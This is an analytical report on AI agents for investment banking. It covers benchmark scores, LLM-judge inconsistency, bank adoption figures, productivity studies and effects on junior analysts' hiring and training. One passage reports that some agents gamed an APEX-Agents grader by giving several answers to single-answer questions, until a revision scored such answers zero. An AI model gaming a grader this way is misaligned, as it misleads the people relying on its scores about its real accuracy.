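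| Judge | System's average score (of 100) | Lead over Qwen alone, with slides (of 100) | Lead over Qwen alone, text only (of 95) | Lead over Claude Opus alone, text only (of 95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 75.5 | 13.6 | 33.6 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus | 76.9 | 16.9 | 29.8 | −4.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 79.8 | 8.5 | 23.2 | −2.1 |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 87.8 | 10.5 | 20.4 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 89.1 | 12.9 | 23.8 | −1.1 |
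| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91.5 | 10.7 | – | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 93.4 | 11.6 | – | – |

In the text-only grading, all five judges preferred the system's version of every document, by an average of 20.4 to 33.6 points. The small model with the system also came close to the much stronger Claude Opus without it. Apart from visual quality and the section on why to choose this bank, the system's largest lead was on consistency and auditability. A registry would be expected to help with these, but the system also has templates, a calculation engine and other checks, and Gibert and colleagues did not test the parts separately.

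The judges agreed on which system was better but disagreed on how good its documents were. Qwen, GLM and Gemini each rated nine or ten of the seventeen documents ready to send without changes, while Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and GPT-6 Luna Pro rated none ready. Differences between judges accounted for 59% of the variation in the final scores, and differences between documents accounted for 14%.

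Even a single judge gave inconsistent scores. Claude Sonnet gave one set of documents an average score of 86.8, then 73.8 five days later, and the researchers could not identify the cause. When Claude Opus graded identical files twice, its scores typically varied enough that a change of less than about 8 points for a single document could be noise. Gaps between models can be far smaller. For example, Model ML put GPT-6 Astra only 0.09 points ahead of Fable 5.1 at making slides.

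The comparison probably favours the system, because its developers had improved it over several rounds on these same seventeen documents, guided partly by Claude Opus's criticism, while Qwen got one attempt at each. No bankers rated the documents as a check on the judges. BankerToolBench's automatic grader is probably more reliable, because it marks narrow criteria and its makers compared its marks with bankers' marks.

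### Newer results on banking tasks

APEX-Agents, from Mercor, which sells expert-written tests and training data, covers investment banking, consulting and law. The best agent scored 24.0% across the three fields when Vidgen, Mann and colleagues introduced the test in *APEX–Agents* in January 2026. Its banking tasks are narrower than BankerToolBench's. According to Lau and colleagues, they take a person 1.4 hours on average, only 17% require a file, and most rubrics have fewer than three criteria.

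In one sample task, the agent gets a finished merger model and must provide eight figures under different offer terms, each correct to two decimal places. An agent that gets five right earns partial credit in the mean score but fails the task. Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents* has the newest banking results, from September.

| AI model | Mean score | Tasks fully right at the first attempt |
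|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 77.1% | 71.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.7% | 69.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.3% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 69.1% | 64.2% |

The two columns are evidence that errors cluster in the same tasks. Gemini met 77.1% of the criteria and got 71.3% of tasks fully right. If every task had two criteria and errors were independent, it would have got only 59% fully right. Tasks with a single criterion would also narrow the gap between the two scores.

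GPT-6 Astra is not among the ten models that Mercor lists, the last with a mean score of 61.5%. It may have scored lower, or Mercor may not have included it. On an earlier Mercor leaderboard, *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, Astra came first in law and consulting but was outside the top three in banking, where Fable 5.1 led with 55.7%. Astra came fourth with 70.3% in Mercor's separate test of single banking questions, which doesn't use agents.

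The rise in the top banking score from 55.7% to 77.1% doesn't measure progress between models, because Mercor revised the test on 8 September. Some agents had been giving several answers to questions with only one correct answer, and the old grader gave them credit if any was right. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) explains that such answers now score zero. Mercor also cut the test to 80 tasks per field and added missing information to the files, which raised scores overall. Its page of banking results still refers to 160 tasks, so it is unclear which version of the test produced the results.

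In the revised test, Astra got 56.3% of tasks right in all four attempts, the highest of any model, although that figure covers all three fields. A bank may value this consistency more than a slightly higher average, because an analyst normally asks once and uses the answer.

*DeepFinance* (Hahn et al., 2026) tested Astra on much longer work in November. Its 21 tasks come from investment banking and private equity and take a professional an average of 27.1 hours. Each includes about 19 files and is graded on an average of 84 criteria. At its maximum reasoning setting, Astra met 57.6% of the criteria, the highest score among 22 model configurations, but the top four were too close to separate statistically. The score is almost the same as GPT-5.4's on BankerToolBench, but DeepFinance's tasks are more than five times as long and its rubrics are different, so the similar scores don't mean that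 models haven't improved since April.

The leading models often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs. Working formulas and a registry would not prevent this. The models also found evidence relevant to a decision but did not act on it. In the Cedar example, an agent with that fault would find four years of litigation costs in the filings and still add the latest $8 million back to EBITDA.

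## Use at banks: adoption figures, experiments and field studies

Benchmarks test an AI agent working alone. At a bank, people decide when to use the agent, correct its output and take responsibility for the result, so a good score doesn't guarantee that anyone saves time. There is almost no evidence yet on how ChatGPT for Financial Services performs at banks. A news search in December for results from Morgan Stanley, Evercore or any other bank found only coverage of the launch. Three months is a short time to approve, set up and measure a new system, and banks may keep their measurements private, so the lack of published results doesn't mean the product has failed. Most of what is known about AI at work in finance concerns other tools.

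### What suppliers and banks report

Suppliers and banks publish many adoption figures, but the number of accounts a bank issues doesn't show how many staff use them, and daily use doesn't show that a tool saves time.

Mitsubishi UFJ Bank, part of the Japanese group MUFG, began rolling out ChatGPT Enterprise at the start of 2026. OpenAI (2026) reported in a May customer story that about 35,000 employees had accounts. All of them had completed training, which the bank required before they could log in. Staff built more than 1,800 custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT with saved instructions for a particular job) in four months, or about one for every 19 accounts. OpenAI did not report how many employees use ChatGPT each week. Kohei Shimano, who heads the bank's AI department, said the main obstacle had been that employees didn't know how to use the tool or what they were allowed to use it for.

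Some American banks report how many employees use their AI tools rather than how many have accounts. *How bottom-line focused financial firms are finding ROI in AI* (Kell, 2026) reports that 90% of Bank of America's employees use its internal assistant, and that 87% of Citigroup's have adopted Stylus, a tool that summarises, compares and translates documents. Citi counts 65 million AI interactions as a result. If the bank has about 200,000 employees, that is roughly 370 per user, or one or two per working day if the total covers a year. OpenAI reports 98% adoption for an assistant at Morgan Stanley, but that assistant predates ChatGPT for Financial Services and was for the bank's wealth-management advisers, not its investment bankers.

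An adoption rate can include people who tried a tool once. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a study of more than 7,000 knowledge workers who had an AI assistant built into their software. The average participant used it in 41% of the weeks studied.

Figures on time saved are scarcer than adoption figures. MUFG employees reported a 20–30% reduction in workload, but only in selected research tasks, such as following AI trends and preparing updates for executives. If those tasks take four hours of a 40-hour week, a 25% cut saves one hour, or 2.5% of the week. Bank of America's figure is closer to a real measurement. This summer it gave more than 18,000 customer service staff an AI agent that suggests what to do during a call, and the average call became nearly a minute shorter.

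In November, PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026) reported that Barclays processes about 120,000 client emails a day with Claude. Saving 30 seconds on each would free 1,000 staff hours a day, but the volume alone doesn't show whether Claude saves any time. The same article reports that the software company FIS and Amalgamated Bank expect an agent to cut the time for investigating suspected money laundering by about 98%, which would reduce a two-hour case to less than three minutes. This figure is a projection, so it isn't evidence of time actually saved.

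If each of Bank of America's 18,000 representatives took 50 calls a day, saving a minute per call would free up to 15,000 hours a day. The bank would gain financially only if it used that time to handle more calls or serve customers better, or if it paid for fewer hours, and it would have to subtract the cost of the AI from any gain. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described a survey by the consulting firm Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% of which reported cost savings from AI of less than 10%. The survey is not specific to banks, and a saving of 8% could still be worth having if the AI was cheap. An AI consultant also told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month.

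### Anthropic, specialists and data companies

OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, announced *Claude for Financial Services* (2025) on 15 July 2025, almost fourteen months before OpenAI's launch. The product offered connectors to S&P Global, FactSet, PitchBook and Daloopa, all of which now supply ChatGPT too. Anthropic later added more connectors, including one for live transcripts of earnings calls, according to *Advancing Claude for Financial Services*.

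In May 2026, Anthropic released ten finance agents for jobs such as building pitchbooks and reviewing valuations. Axios' *Anthropic deepens its ties to Wall Street* (2026) reported that Claude would also carry context between Microsoft programs, so a change to a financial model in Excel would appear in the PowerPoint slides. If this works reliably, it would prevent many of the conflicts between files that lowered agents' scores on BankerToolBench.

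Axios called Anthropic the dominant AI provider on Wall Street. Two months earlier, EMARKETER's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT tools for financial services* had also judged Anthropic to be more embedded in finance work than OpenAI. Both judgements predate ChatGPT for Financial Services. More recently, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic counted the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 among its clients in its IPO filing. This claim deserves more trust than an advertisement because a company risks legal action if it misleads investors in such a filing. But it doesn't show how widely each bank uses Claude, and the banks may also be OpenAI's clients.

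A bank with business ties to an AI company has a reason to speak well of it in public, whatever the bank's staff think of the software. Morgan Stanley began working with OpenAI in 2022 and helped design ChatGPT for Financial Services, but Kell reports that it also works closely with Anthropic and xAI. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs among the banks handling the share sale.

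Anthropic's customers also claim large gains. AIG's chief executive said that Claude had made the insurer's reviews of new business more than five times faster in early rollouts and raised the accuracy of its data from 75% to over 90%. These are before-and-after figures for insurance underwriting, with no comparison group.

Specialist suppliers such as Model ML build finance software on other companies' models. FundamentalLabs, another supplier, used Claude Opus 4 to build an Excel agent that passed five of the seven levels of a financial modelling competition in 2025. These firms can concentrate on formulas and formatting, but they have to compete with the AI companies they buy from.

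Data companies are in an awkward position because they sell rival AI tools. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) describes several. FactSet introduced its Mercury assistant (unrelated to OpenAI's Project Mercury) in December 2023, with a tool that assembles pitchbooks from linked Excel files. S&P's Capital IQ introduced ChatIQ in November 2024, and Bloomberg introduced a tool for answering questions about company documents in April 2025.

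If ChatGPT makes FactSet's data more useful, banks have more reason to keep paying for it. But if bankers stop opening FactSet's own software, they may stop caring which company supplies the data, and FactSet could lose them to a cheaper supplier. To protect itself, FactSet can use its licences to limit what ChatGPT may retrieve or charge extra for it. So far the data companies have mostly chosen to supply everyone. EMARKETER saw a trend towards integration rather than replacement, and noted that nearly 40% of financial professionals worldwide said that data sets from different sources do not match, a problem that also affects any product that draws on several suppliers.

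### One product or several models

Turley hopes that large banks will need only "the one product", and there are practical arguments for this. A bank that uses a single product sets up permissions, information barriers, logs and templates once. Its compliance staff search one archive, and an analyst who moves from the healthcare team to the industrials team already knows the tool. Each extra supplier adds a contract, a security review and another system that could leak a client's plans.

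The main argument for using several models is that no company stays ahead at everything. In September's tests, GPT-6 Astra led in some kinds of financial work, and Google's and Anthropic's models led in others. A bank with two suppliers can also keep working if one has an outage, and can negotiate prices from a stronger position.

Whether a bank would save money by adding a cheaper second system depends partly on volume. If 500 bankers each ran ten tasks a week at $33, the price of the hypothetical task in the first section, the bank would spend $165,000 a week. In Model ML's September comparison, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher than Astra on financial workflows and cost 72% less. Moving a quarter of the bank's tasks to a model with that discount would save about $30,000 a week, or $1.5 million a year. That would pay for a few people to run the second system, but perhaps not for the lawyers,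 connectors and testing as well. With 5,000 bankers, the saving would be ten times larger, while most of those costs would grow more slowly.

A large bank can therefore justify using several suppliers more easily than a small advisory firm can, although OpenAI is pitching its single product to large banks. As a compromise, a bank could give its deal teams one product and let its engineers choose among models for jobs that don't need slide templates, such as sorting emails.

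### Experiments outside banking

None of the adoption figures shows what staff would have achieved without AI. For that, researchers need a comparison group.

*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) describes a field experiment with two kinds of task. On a task with documents, the group using generative AI scored 17% higher for quality than the control group, and its completion time was 34% better. On a task with data, it scored 12% lower for quality and saved no significant time. Investment banking involves both kinds of work, since analysts summarise contracts and build tables of comparable companies. AI models have become much better with figures since then, so the loss on the data task may have shrunk or disappeared. Still, a bank that averaged results across the two kinds of task could miss a loss on one of them.

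Results from other professions are mostly favourable. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* summarises an experiment in which management consultants, who like bankers produce slides and analysis for clients, completed 12.2% more tasks with AI and worked 25.1% faster. In legal work, AI tools raised the quality produced per minute by 34% to 140%, depending on the tool and the task. One tool retrieved legal sources for the model, much as OpenAI's product retrieves financial data. But *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) warns that laboratory trials often lack realism. In the trials it reviews, AI reliably sped up writing but had mixed effects on quality.

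Effects can be much smaller in a real job. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports on an experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Staff with access to an AI assistant identified the customer's issue 8.2% faster, a saving of only 3.2 seconds, and whole chats became 1.1% shorter. Customers' ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Answering shoppers has little in common with valuing companies, but the method is useful to banks. The researchers measured the effect of having access, whether or not each person used the assistant, and a bank needs that figure if it pays for everyone's access.

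### Accountants

Accountants, like bankers, work with company figures. Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms. According to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*, those who used AI finished monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner and kept records that were 12% more detailed. They also moved about 8.5% of their time, or 3.4 hours of a 40-hour week, from data entry to work such as checking quality and talking to clients.

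The study's most quoted result is that accountants using AI supported 55% more clients a week, but CFO Brew (2025) reports no significant difference in the number of unique clients overall. An accountant with the same 20 clients might have worked for 14 of them in a typical week instead of 9. The 55% figure therefore doesn't measure business growth, though it may reflect better service.

Choi and Xie did not assign AI at random, so the accountants who used it may already have been faster or better organised. Their sample was also narrow. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) points out that nearly everyone surveyed used software from the researchers' partner company.

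Experienced accountants gained the most from AI. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, explains that they stepped in when the software reported low confidence in an answer, while junior staff were more likely to accept it anyway. This should worry banks, where an analyst two years out of university is the person most likely to ask ChatGPT for Cedar's adjusted EBITDA. A bank does have an associate and a vice-president to review the analyst's work, which a small accounting firm may not. The speed gains are less relevant to banking because the accountants used AI mainly for bookkeeping and hardly at all for valuation.

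### Equity analysts with FactSet's AI

Xue and colleagues studied the work closest to equity research, the product's second use. FactSet made Mercury available to its existing subscribers in December 2023 at no extra cost. Like OpenAI's product, Mercury combines a language model with licensed financial data.

The researchers collected analysts' reports on American companies from January 2022 to October 2024. Their final sample has 46,853 report-company pairs from 413 analyst teams at 21 brokerages. They compared the change in reports that cited FactSet after Mercury arrived with the change in other reports over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affected both groups equally. For example, the number of sources rose from about 19 to 24 in FactSet reports but stayed roughly flat in the others.

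| Measure | Change in FactSet reports, relative to others |
|---|---|
| Distinct sources | 26% more |
| Topics covered | 24% more |
| Analytical methods | 21% more |
| Publication within three days of results | More likely |
| Accuracy of the earnings forecast | 0.157 standard deviations lower |
| Unusual trading in the shares around publication | 21% lower |

Analysts produced fuller reports sooner, but their forecasts became less accurate relative to those of other analysts covering the same company. If analysts' errors in forecasting Birch's earnings per share had a standard deviation of 10 cents, the loss of accuracy would be about 1.6 cents a share. That is small for one forecast, but investors pay research analysts largely for their forecasts, and the weaker trading suggests that investors also found less in the reports to act on.

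The loss was concentrated among busy analysts, meaning those who covered many companies, worked in small teams or revised forecasts for two or more companies on the same day. It was small or absent among the rest. The FactSet reports also contained more conflicting evidence, with some signs pointing to higher earnings and others to lower. Xue and colleagues conclude that AI made information easier to find but left analysts with more of it to check and weigh, and that busy analysts didn't have enough attention to do so.

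False information from the AI might instead have caused the errors. To test this, the researchers trained a statistical program to predict earnings from the signals in the same reports, together with company accounts and other analysts' recent forecasts. Its predictions did not get worse after Mercury arrived, which suggests the information was still sound. The test isn't conclusive, because the other analysts' forecasts could have kept the program accurate even if some of the new material was wrong.

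A more serious weakness is that Xue and colleagues could see whether a report cited FactSet, but not whether its author had used Mercury. Another is that analysts chose their own data supplier. The share of reports citing FactSet rose from about 25% to nearly 50%, so the later users may have differed from the earlier ones. The researchers found no similar changes in reports that cited Bloomberg, Refinitiv or Capital IQ, so an industry-wide trend is unlikely to explain the changes in reports that cited FactSet.

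GPT-6 Astra is far more capable than the models of 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI's citations should make checking quicker, but an analyst will have no more time than before on a morning when three of her companies report. A research department that adopts the product should pay particular attention to the accuracy of forecasts made on those days. This applies less closely to pitchbooks, because bankers don't publish forecasts that the next quarter's results will prove right or wrong.

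### A trial that a bank could run

A bank could learn more about the product from a trial with its own teams than from any of these studies. A bank with 60 six-person deal teams, for example, could pair teams that do similar work and toss a coin to decide which team in each pair gets the product now and which waits three months. Assigning the product by team works better than assigning it by individual, because colleagues on a deal share files and an analyst without access could ask a friend to run his request. The waiting teams would keep all their usual tools, including any AI they already have, so the trial would measure what this product adds.

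Live deals differ too much to compare quality fairly, so each banker should also do a standard task from a finished deal, such as valuing a company like Birch and presenting the result on five slides. Senior bankers from outside the teams then grade the files without knowing which group made them. Templates and file properties could reveal the group, so both groups should use the same template and someone should remove the properties. Two graders should mark each file and a third should settle disagreements, as in the check of BankerToolBench's grader. They should record critical errors separately from the overall mark, so that attractive slides can't make up for a balance sheet that doesn't balance.

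The bank also has to count everyone's hours, including the associate's and vice-president's review time. In this invented example, an analyst's hour costs the bank $100, an associate's $200 and a vice-president's $300.

| | Without the product | With the product |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 5 hours, $500 | 2.5 hours, $250 |
| Associate's review | 1 hour, $200 | 2 hours, $400 |
| Vice-president's review | 0.5 hours, $150 | 1 hour, $300 |
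| AI | – | $33 |
| Total | 6.5 hours, $850 | 5.5 hours, $983 |

The team saved an hour overall, but the task cost 16% more because higher-paid staff spent longer checking the work. A survey of the analysts alone would show only that the product halved their work. With better drafts or citations that are quicker to check, review might take no longer than before, and the cost would fall to $633.

Whether the trial could detect a saving of one hour depends on its size. Let n be the number of bankers in each group, m the number in each team, s the standard deviation of the time a task takes, and ρ the correlation between teammates' times. The smallest difference that the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting is about

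2.8 × s × √(2 × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / n).

With 180 bankers in each group, teams of six, a standard deviation of two hours and a correlation of 0.1 within teams, the smallest average saving the trial could reliably detect is about 43 minutes. The trial would probably detect a one-hour saving if everyone with access used the product. If only 60% of them did and the others saved nothing, the average saving would be 36 minutes, and the trial could easily miss it. The bank should still compare the groups by access rather than by use, as the Alibaba researchers did, because the people who choose to use a tool are often those it suits best. Usage logs can help explain a small effect.

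A change in error rates is harder to detect than a change in time. If 20% of files have a critical error without the product and 30% have one with it, the bank would need about 290 files in each group to have the same chance of detecting the difference, and more after accounting for similarities in work within teams. Each banker would therefore have to do at least two standard tasks, and probably three.

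The bank should ask OpenAI to keep the same model throughout the trial, or at least record the date of any change. It should write down its measures before the trial starts and give the analysis to someone who did not choose the product. In the research department, the bank can avoid the need for graders by comparing each analyst's forecasts with the earnings that companies later report. It can count days when several companies report separately from other days.

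## Jobs and training of junior bankers

A bank could run a trial to measure how many hours the product saves, but it would still have to decide how to use them. It could send analysts home earlier, pitch to more clients or hire fewer graduates. On launch day, Lucy (2026) wrote in *OpenAI launches financial tool for Wall Street bankers* that the product may threaten the role of junior analysts. It is too new to have measurably affected employment, so the evidence consists of people's expectations, banks' statements about hiring, and data on AI and jobs in general.

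### More work or fewer analysts

When asked whether the product would reduce the hiring of junior bankers, Turley called it a productivity tool, according to 杨's article *研究员要失业了？* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. He compared it to Microsoft Excel, which he said had changed the industry by letting people do better analysis in less time.

The comparison is partly right. Before spreadsheets, raising Birch's discount rate from 9% to 10% meant reworking every year's cash flow by hand. Once the change took seconds, bankers could ask for a grid of rates, and somebody had to prepare and check it. If ChatGPT makes pitchbooks quicker to produce, managing directors may likewise ask for more of them. But with Excel, a person decides what goes in each cell, whereas ChatGPT can take a whole request and return a draft. Turley also said OpenAI was "effectively teaching ChatGPT to research like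 an analyst" (Chepkova, 2026, *OpenAI Builds Finance-Focused ChatGPT for Banks and Analysts*). That is closer to an analyst's job than anything Excel does. OpenAI also has a reason to play down job losses, because it needs junior bankers to use the product willingly.

The chief executive of an investment bank took the opposite view in an interview with Max Adams, a coach who did not name him. The chief executive said that Claude and Rogo, an AI tool for finance, could do most of an analyst's tasks faster and more accurately, so banks need fewer analysts (Adams, 2026, *Wall Street’s AI strategy could destroy its leadership pipeline*). Analysts at large firms can earn six-figure salaries before bonuses, and a bank whose rivals cut that cost will feel pressure to follow. The tests of complete files do not support so strong a claim about accuracy, but a bank can still manage with fewer analysts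 if an associate can fix the mistakes in ChatGPT's draft as quickly as she now fixes those in an analyst's.

Adams disagrees with the chief executive. He wants banks to reason that if AI makes analysts twice as productive, they should hire twice as many. That would produce four times as much work, and a bank would need enough clients and senior bankers to use it in pitches, so a smaller expansion is easier to imagine. Liz McKeever of the recruitment firm Robert Walters takes a position between the two. In City AM's *‘It probably could do my job’*, she says that routine analysis is more vulnerable to automation, but that AI can't simply replace a whole pipeline of junior staff. She expects analysts' work to shift towards interpretation and oversight.

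### An 80-hour week before and after

Suppose an analyst works 80 hours a week and spends 60% of them preparing spreadsheets and slides, 10% reviewing work and 30% on other work such as calls and meetings. Suppose also that the product halves preparation time, but checking its output doubles review time.

| Activity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 48 hours | 24 hours |
| Review | 8 hours | 16 hours |
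| Everything else | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Total | 80 hours | 64 hours |

The analyst spends 24 fewer hours on preparation but eight more on review, for a net saving of 16 hours, or 20% of the week. A bank with 100 such analysts could use the saved time in several ways.

| The bank's choice | Analysts | Hours each | Amount of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut jobs | 80 | 80 | Unchanged |
| Cut hours | 100 | 64 | Unchanged |
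| Cut some of both | 90 | 71 | Unchanged |
| Take on more work | 100 | 80 | 25% more |

The number of jobs would therefore fall by 20% only if the bank took on no extra work and kept hours the same. Banks have plenty of room to shorten an 80-hour week, and they lose analysts partly because of the long hours.

An average time saving of 20% may also not let a bank cut its team of analysts by 20%. If 50 deals have two analysts each, the saving is 0.4 of an analyst per deal, which the bank can use only by sharing analysts between deals. Sharing fails when two clients want their slides on the same morning, and banks staff for their busiest nights.

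If checking took no longer than before, the week would shrink further, to 56 hours, a saving of 30%. The calculated saving would be the same if associates did all the extra checking, but the bank would then need more of their time, which costs more.

### Learning by doing the routine work

The third view is that a bank needs analysts because they will become its senior bankers. Debasish Patnaik, who leads McKinsey's AI consulting arm, QuantumBlack, calls banking "an apprenticeship business" in Fortune's *Banks lay groundwork for mass workforce cuts as AI takes hold* (2026) and says that "senior judgment cannot be manufactured laterally". Adams makes the same argument. Carissa Robb, a consultant and former TD Bank executive, says in *When AI does entry-level work, how do rookies learn the ropes?* (Crosman, 2026) that companies need new ways to combine apprenticeship with the use of AI. None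 of the three is a junior banker, the group with the most to lose if the argument is right.

The strongest version of the argument starts with the review work that AI creates. By searching Birch's annual report for the factory closure and arguing with an associate about whether the cost will recur, an analyst learns where companies put such items and why they matter. If she has only been given an adjusted EBITDA of $100 million with a correct citation, she may not think to ask about them. Yet under the new division of labour she spends a quarter of her week (16 of 64 hours) checking, the task she has had least chance to learn. The accounting study in the previous section found a similar weakness in junior accountants, who were more likely than experienced ones to accept the software's low-confidence answers.

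However, much of the routine work, such as moving footnotes, teaches analysts very little about judging companies. If the product prepares the first draft, an analyst might work on 30 valuations in a year instead of 15 and hear a senior banker criticise every one. Whether she learns more or less would depend on how much of an analyst's judgement comes from building the spreadsheet and how much comes from the criticism. A bank could find out by extending its trial to a year and then asking both groups to find ten planted errors in a finished merger model without using AI. If the routine work wasn't teaching them much, the analysts who had used the product should find as many errors as the others.

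Routine work also helps a bank choose whom to promote. Levine (2025), in *OpenAI Is Building a Banker*, points out that new analysts are unlikely to have brilliant insights into a client's needs, so they prove themselves by preparing materials carefully. If ChatGPT makes every analyst's slides tidy, managers will need another way to identify the careful analysts, such as counting the mistakes each one catches in ChatGPT's drafts.

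The need for future associates also limits how far a bank can cut its analyst class. Suppose it hires 50 analysts a year and promotes 20 of them to associate. If it cuts the class by 20%, to 40, it can still fill those 20 posts by promoting half the class instead of 40%. If it cuts the class by two-thirds, to about 17, it can't fill them even if nobody leaves. The bank could recruit associates from its rivals, but only if the rivals keep training them. Each bank therefore has a reason to let others pay for the training, and if they all do, there will be too few associates to hire.

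Employers may instead expect more of beginners from the start. Adams cites an analysis by the accounting and consulting firm PwC of 2.4 million entry-level jobs in the United States. The jobs most exposed to AI were seven times as likely as the least exposed to require skills usually expected of senior staff, such as leadership. This ratio doesn't show how common such requirements are, since it could mean 7% against 1% or 70% against 10%. Employers can also require leadership in junior jobs without anyone having taught it.

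### What banks have done and what they predict

Patnaik gave the largest figure in this debate, saying in June that banks were cutting junior analyst classes "by as much as two-thirds". That is a maximum, and he named no bank. He also said that banks find about 62% of their AI staff in those classes, so a bank that hires fewer junior analysts also reduces its supply of people who can run the new tools. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, so Patnaik is well placed to know banks' plans but also has an interest in making change seem urgent.

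Banks' own figures are less dramatic. *美国银行业初级岗位数量减少 AI影响或正显现* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese news service Sina Finance (新浪财经), reported data from Revelio Labs, which analyses employment records, and replies from Bank of America and JPMorgan. 董's *全球大行正“达成共识”* gave Bank of America's aim for its total headcount, and Butcher's *Goldman Sachs euphemistically explained yesterday why banking careers aren't what they used to be* gave Goldman's figures. Fortune reported the forecasts by the other banks' leaders.

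| Bank | What has happened | Plan or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | Hired more than 14,000 early-career staff in each of the past two years | A similar number in 2026, with total headcount flat |
| JPMorgan Chase | Kept junior headcount stable for three years, by its own account | Chief executive says AI "will eliminate jobs" |
| Goldman Sachs | Had 800 fewer staff in September 2026 than a year earlier | Finance chief expects growth to require less spending on staff |
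| Citigroup | Junior and senior numbers have moved apart since 2022, according to Revelio | Chief executive says some jobs "will no longer be required" |
| Wells Fargo | Has fewer junior and senior staff than in 2022, according to Revelio | – |

The figures in the middle column cover whole banks, including branches and call centres. They don't give the size of any investment banking analyst class, so they can't confirm or refute Patnaik's claim. Bank of America also expected 2,000 summer interns and another 2,000 full-time recruits in June, spread over eight lines of business. The difference between 2,000 and 14,000 shows how much the figures depend on whom a bank counts as early-career.

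A bank can hire thousands of graduates without increasing its headcount, because people leave every year. Goldman's headcount rose by 1,300 in the third quarter, when it took on up to 2,500 graduates and other entry-level recruits. Without them, headcount would have fallen by as many as 1,200. Even with these recruits, the bank's total workforce shrank over the year.

Some of the restraint consists of hiring freezes, which attract less attention than redundancies. Crosman (2026), in *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs*, reported in July that banks were freezing hiring in some areas as they deployed more AI. The leaders' forecasts are harder to use because they give no dates or numbers for analysts. According to Fortune, banks are mainly applying AI to customer service and to monitoring transactions and trades. David Parsons, an employment lawyer, thinks jobs are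 vulnerable in the "middle office", the departments such as risk and compliance that support client-facing staff.

Banks may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. 赵 reported in *"替代低价值人力资本"！华尔街AI化提速，应届毕业生与AI抢饭碗* that some observers suspect this. A chief executive who attributes redundancies to new technology sounds more forward-looking than one who admits hiring too many people.

### The forecast of October 2025

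*Sam Altman's OpenAI is coming for Wall Street's grunt workers* (Paoli, 2025) quoted a prediction from Shawn DuBravac, an economist who heads the research firm Avrio Institute. He expected firms to move quickly within a year to try to automate 60% to 70% of the time that analysts spent on lower-level tasks, such as formatting spreadsheets, building financial models and assembling pitchbooks. The article followed news of Project Mercury, OpenAI's effort to have former bankers build examples for its models.

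His year ended in October 2026, and by then firms had clearly begun trying to automate analysts' work. Anthropic had released agents for building pitchbooks and reviewing valuations, and Morgan Stanley and Evercore had helped OpenAI design a product for the same work. No bank has published the share of analysts' time it set out to automate, so the 60% to 70% remains unconfirmed even as an aim, and it is not a measure of the time banks would save. The closest reported result is MUFG's 20–30% reduction in selected research tasks, which came from a different product and different work.

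The forecast also covers only part of the week, so the total saving would be less than 60% to 70%. If lower-level tasks take 48 hours of an 80-hour week, automating 60% to 70% of them would free 29 to 34 hours. Eight hours of extra review would reduce the saving to 21 to 26 hours, or roughly a quarter to a third of the week.

DuBravac did not expect this to destroy many jobs. He could see headcount "staying mostly flat", with lighter workloads in some areas and heavier ones in others, and thought analysts would take on more complex financial models earlier in their careers. So far his forecast fits the statements from Bank of America and JPMorgan better than it fits Patnaik's. In a March 2025 McKinsey survey cited by Paoli, 30% of respondents expected generative AI to increase headcount in strategy and corporate finance within three years, 29% expected no change, and just under a third expected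 a reduction.

### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

Researchers have better data on young workers in general than on bankers. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This result does not show mass unemployment, and the paper's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*.

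The 19% is a gap between groups and could arise without anyone losing a job. If employment grew by 23% in the comparison group and stayed flat in the exposed group, the exposed group would end up about 19% behind. In their first study, in 2025, the same researchers used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to compare workers within the same firms. This method removes the effect of anything that affects a whole firm equally, such as a bad year for sales, but not of shocks that hit one occupation harder than another. The exposed group includes software developers and customer service staff, whose prospects may differ greatly from those of bankers.

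The Banque de France, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. It found no discernible fall in total headcount. Both can be true because new recruits are a small part of any workforce. If a company of 10,000 people usually hires 300 young permanent staff a year and cuts that by a fifth, its headcount after a year is only 0.6% lower than it would have been. The fall in permanent hiring doesn't show whether employers took on more young people under temporary contracts. Comparing occupations before and after 2022 also can't by itself separate the effect of AI from that of other changes since then.

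Revelio found that junior jobs at US banks had fallen by almost 5% since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, while middle and senior jobs continued to grow. Goldman Sachs had more staff at both levels, even though its total fell over the latest year. Revelio draws on public employment records, including LinkedIn profiles, which people often forget to update. JPMorgan said it could not verify the findings without knowing the data and definitions. It added that job advertisements can understate hiring because one advertisement may lead to several hires, but this objection applies less to a count of people's profiles.

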